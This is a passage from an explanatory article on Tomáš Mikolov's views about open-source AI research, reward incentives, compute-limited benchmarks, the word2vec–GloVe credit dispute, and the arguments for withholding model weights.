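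| ThinkingCap (2026) | No training code on the model's page | Free versions public, Pro versions paid | Some training datasets named | Described only in general terms |

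## What does he say about closed research and the harms of openness?

By 2023 Mikolov thought the open release he had promoted for over a decade was also doing some damage. When TU Delft's interviewer asked whether open-sourcing had downsides, he answered, "I think so."

His first worry was about students. He said new researchers should try to build their own models, but their first attempts have to compete with systems that many people have gradually improved for years. It is much easier to download someone else's code or a pretrained model, change a detail and publish the result. That system is usually complicated, and the student probably doesn't fully understand it.

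He called this dangerous for science because it "locks us in a local optimum". A local optimum is a solution that is better than all similar ones but may not be the best overall. He thinks researchers over-explore a few dominant ideas and hardly anyone looks for a replacement. If the idea everyone builds on is flawed, all the later work has the same flaw. He admitted that the open code and public benchmarks he had argued for might have strengthened this herding.

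When the interviewer suggested that this sounded like a reason to open-source less, Mikolov disagreed. He said open-sourcing is "great, and we should continue", because researchers did not trust each other's results when code and data were private. But he wanted the field to stop rewarding minor tweaks that bring little or no improvement.

### Is openness or the reward system to blame?

Mikolov blamed open-sourcing "and publish-or-perish together" for an environment that doesn't reward risk. He did not say how much each contributes, but an example with invented numbers helps to separate them. Suppose a conference accepts a quarter of papers, whether they present a new idea or a small change. A new idea takes a student a year. A small change takes six months if the student has to write all the code, and two months if the student can download it.

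| Plan for the year | Papers submitted | Chance of at least one acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| One new idea | 1 | 25% |
| Small changes, own code | 2 | 44% |
| Small changes, downloaded code | 6 | 82% |

Small changes are the safer plan even without downloaded code, so the bias toward them comes from counting papers, though open code makes it much stronger. If a career depended on one important paper instead, six small changes would be worth little, however quickly the student wrote them up. The example is also too favorable to new ideas, since Mikolov says reviewers often reject them for not beating the best existing score. But it leaves out the time that downloaded code can save a student with a new idea, who doesn't have to rebuild older methods for comparison.

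There is also some historical evidence that openness is not the main cause of stagnation. Mikolov says language modelling stagnated in the years when researchers kept their data private. Some good toolkits were public by then, so this evidence is imperfect, but closed research clearly did not prevent the stagnation.

Mikolov said that fashions in research are not new. As a student, he was puzzled by the popularity of latent Dirichlet allocation, a method for finding topics in documents, because it seemed to work no better than simpler methods. He thought researchers later over-hyped generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. He considers the problem worse now because information spreads faster and a few prominent scientists have so much influence over junior ones, though neither of these causes depends on anyone publishing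 code.

He also blames reviewers. Given two papers with similar ideas, he said, a poor reviewer prefers the one with a dozen unnecessary tweaks because it looks like more work. He cited an experiment at the conference now called NeurIPS, in which separate groups of reviewers judged the same papers. As he remembered it, the groups agreed strongly only on the very poor ones. In the 2014 experiment, two committees disagreed on about a quarter of the 166 papers they both reviewed. When decisions are this unpredictable, it makes sense to submit many quick papers.

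His remedy is to record how well each reviewer predicts which papers will succeed. The reviewers who rejected word2vec would have lost points under this system. But it could easily make herding worse. If success means citations, reviewers can score well by backing papers on already popular topics, which collect more citations. Mikolov also wants conferences to reward novelty and simplicity directly, which fits his diagnosis better, though he accepts that both are hard to measure.

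So the reward system looks like the main cause, with open code making its effects worse. Withholding code would leave the pressure to publish in place and stop other researchers from checking the results.

### A contest with equal computers

Open code does not help much if only a few groups can afford to run it. Mikolov compared academic research to an Olympic running race in which some competitors have bicycles. He said that students may have better ideas than technology companies, but that conferences reject the students' papers because a company with more graphics cards gets a better score.

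He proposed that conferences create benchmark tracks with a computing limit. Researchers would submit their code with the paper, and the code would have to train a model within a set number of hours on a standard machine. Requiring working code would also enforce openness, at least towards the organisers.

Mikolov conceded a weakness in the plan. Before training, a researcher must choose many settings, called hyperparameters, such as the size of the network and how strongly it reacts to each error. A rich group could try thousands of combinations in private and submit only the best one. The submitted program would run within the time limit even though the search for its settings had exceeded it. He still thought the competition would "at least" be fairer than it is now.

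Evidence from word vectors suggests that this is a serious weakness. According to *Word Embeddings* (2021), a set of Princeton course slides, the settings affect results more than the choice of algorithm or extra training data. The slides also report that older word-counting methods, when extensively tuned, perform about as well as word2vec and GloVe. A benchmark ranking of algorithms may therefore partly reflect how thoroughly researchers tuned each one.

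A shorter time limit reduces the advantage without removing it. Suppose the scores from different settings follow a bell curve, and a student can do 10 runs while a company can do 1,000. On average, the student's best score will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and the company's about 3.2, a gap of 1.7. If a shorter limit lets both do a hundred times as many runs, the student can try 1,000 settings and the company 100,000. The company's best score rises to about 4.4, but the gap narrows to about 1.1, because each additional run raises the expected best score by less.

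The NanoGPT speedrun, which the researcher Keller Jordan started in 2024, comes close to what Mikolov described. It ranks contestants by how quickly they reach a set score, whereas he would compare scores after a fixed training time. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 graphics cards to train a small language model on a fixed collection of web text until it reaches a loss of 3.28, which equals a perplexity of about 27 per token. The starting program took 45 minutes. The record was about three minutes in early 2025 and under two and a half by late that year. Contestants publish their code and training logs, and they must repeat their runs to show that a record wasn't luck.

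A three-minute run needs eight expensive cards at once, but renting them at $2.50 an hour each costs only about a dollar per run, so a student can afford hundreds of attempts. The weakness Mikolov conceded remains, because the clock measures only the final program, with no penalty for the thousands of runs that may have gone into finding it.

Many of the records came from the kind of small change he complains about. But the contest also produced Muon, a new method for updating a network during training. The Chinese company Moonshot used a version of it in 2025 to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. So an open contest with limited computing can lead to an idea that works on a far larger scale. One success doesn't show how often that happens, and methods that win on small models may fail on large ones.

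Mikolov said that Matt Mahoney had already considered the problem when he proposed his compression challenge. The Hutter Prize limits running time and memory and bars graphics cards. It also adds the size of the program to the size of the compressed text, which stops entrants from hiding the text inside the program. Like the speedrun, it doesn't limit how long entrants spend searching for good settings beforehand.

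In September 2025, Mikolov's company asked the community for help making AI radically more efficient, according to the headline on Lupa.cz's *Názory k článku* (2025), a page of reader comments.

### The dispute over GloVe

Open release also lets rivals learn from a program, which can lead to arguments about credit. Mikolov made such a complaint on Facebook on 13 December 2023, just after word2vec won its award at NeurIPS. He said that GloVe, a program for learning word vectors that Jeffrey Pennington, Richard Socher and Christopher Manning of Stanford published in 2014, "copied many tricks" from word2vec. He also called it a step backwards, saying it was slower, needed more memory and produced worse vectors. In his view, it became popular because the Stanford group offered vectors trained on much more text.

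GloVe learns from the same kind of information by a different route. Word2vec goes through the text and adjusts its vectors one word pair at a time. GloVe first counts how often each pair of words appears close together in the whole text, then looks for vectors that reproduce those counts. For words i and j, with vectors w and w̃ and a count of X, it tries to achieve

w_i · w̃_j + b_i + b̃_j ≈ log X_ij

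where the two b terms adjust for how common each word is. Rare pairs count for less, since their counts are unreliable. A pair that appears fewer than 100 times gets a weight of (X/100)^(3/4), so a pair seen six times has about 12 percent of the weight of a pair seen 100 times.

Word2vec also uses the power 3/4 when it draws random words. The Stanford group pointed out the resemblance in their paper and cited Mikolov for it. *On word embeddings*, an online guide to these methods, explains more generally that GloVe is designed to encode meaning in the differences between vectors, while word2vec seemingly does so by accident.

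Socher replied on 16 December. He congratulated Mikolov and called the award well deserved, but said it was unclear why Mikolov complained of copying when the GloVe paper cited him seven times. Socher defended using counts as a clever idea that made the method easier to scale. He also argued that people often reach similar ideas at about the same time. As a beginner, he said, he had invented what he called recursive neural networks, but later found that researchers had described the idea in the 1980s.

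Seven citations are good evidence against any suggestion that the Stanford group hid their debt to word2vec, but they can't show how much of GloVe's performance came from the borrowed tricks. That question is fair because settings matter so much for word vectors.

Outside tests support some of Mikolov's technical complaints. A year after word2vec's release, RARE Technologies found similar accuracy on analogy questions, 67.1 percent for GloVe and 68.3 percent for word2vec. The Stanford group had reported 75 percent for its best vectors, but those were trained on a much larger text collection. As Mikolov said, GloVe needed more memory, about 15 times as much, but in that test it trained in about half the time, contrary to his claim that it was slower. The research community evidently valued both methods, since the GloVe paper received its own ten-year award from the Association for Computational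 Linguistics in 2024.

Openness made word2vec's tricks easy to borrow, but it also let the Stanford group run word2vec for their own comparison and let RARE Technologies test both word2vec and GloVe. Keeping ideas inside a company does not prevent disputes over credit either. In the same Facebook post, Mikolov said he had discussed an idea for machine translation with Ilya Sutskever and Quoc Le at Google, and that their well-known 2014 paper left him out of its acknowledgements. The paper does cite his published work on language models. Outsiders cannot easily check what the three men said to each other, but they can compare the code of word2vec and GloVe.

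### His remarks on closed laboratories

Mikolov ended the December 2023 post by warning readers not to put too much faith in people who want to monopolise a technology built by dozens or hundreds of scientists while claiming to act for the good of humanity. He did not name a person or a company. The description fits a common criticism of OpenAI, but saying that he meant OpenAI would be a guess. He was objecting to monopoly rather than to any particular decision to withhold a model.

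His other known remarks are less relevant. In the January 2023 interview he criticised the computing advantage of "tech giants" but didn't discuss whether they should publish their models. In December 2023 CIIRC listed a podcast with him under a title about Elon Musk thinking first of all about money, though the wording may not be Mikolov's. In January 2024 Mikolov appeared on the podcast of the Czech journalist Čestmír Strakatý. CIIRC's *Tomáš Mikolov in podcast of Čestmír Strakatý* quotes Strakatý's summary, which includes the statement that "AI is not a threat". Those are Strakatý's words, and it's unclear from them which threat he meant.

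In these remarks he doesn't take a position on OpenAI or any other named laboratory that withholds its models or methods. His view can't be inferred from his earlier complaints about private data, because he was criticising academics who published scores that nobody could check. A company that sells access to a model may have different reasons for secrecy. His own company now sells Pro versions of its models, so he evidently does not object to every paid or restricted release.

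### The case for withholding a model

The best argument for keeping a model closed is that someone could use it to do harm. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for abuse, block a user or switch the model off. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do any of this, because it cannot recall the copies. Even if the company trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, anyone with the weights can train it further until it stops refusing.

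OpenAI made this argument in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text. The company worried that people would use it to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others or automate spam. It first released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. Larger versions followed in May and August, and in November it released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

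Critics could take this as a sign that the fear was exaggerated, while defenders could reply that the delay gave people time to prepare. The outcome doesn't show who is right, because nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February. But it did show that when the method is public, withholding a model delays others only for a limited time. In August 2019, two computer science graduates built and released their own version of the full model using about $50,000 worth of computing.

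A developer can also compromise by removing dangerous material, such as instructions for cyberattacks, from the training data before publishing the weights. Outsiders can still study the model, and it should be less useful to an attacker. But someone with enough skill could train the published model on the missing material, so filtering can make misuse harder but can't rule it out.

Mikolov has touched on danger only in general terms. *Czech AI Celebrity Tomáš Mikolov on DV TV!* (Tyl, 2018) summarises his 2018 interview with the Czech online programme DVTV. According to the summary, he said that stronger technology brings a greater risk of something dangerous happening, but that he was an optimist and expected AI to be safer than weapons. He also thought at the time that real AI was still a long way off. This forecast about AI as a whole doesn't address whether publishing a particular model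 would make an attack easier.

Mikolov's argument from verification does not answer the misuse argument either. Someone who fears misuse can agree that outsiders must be able to check results, and suggest that a laboratory give selected researchers access to the model without publishing it. The problem with this arrangement is that the laboratory chooses who gets access and can turn away its critics. A defender of openness could build a reply on this problem, or on the danger of monopoly that Mikolov mentioned in December 2023, but he does not develop either point into such a reply in these remarks.

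His early releases offer little guidance, because they carried much less risk. Word2vec, released in 2013, finds related words, which is of little use for breaking into a computer network. The harms he described in 2023, such as wasted effort and neglected ideas, all affect research itself. Researchers can repair those harms later by changing what they reward, but a laboratory cannot take back a dangerous model once thousands of people have copied it.
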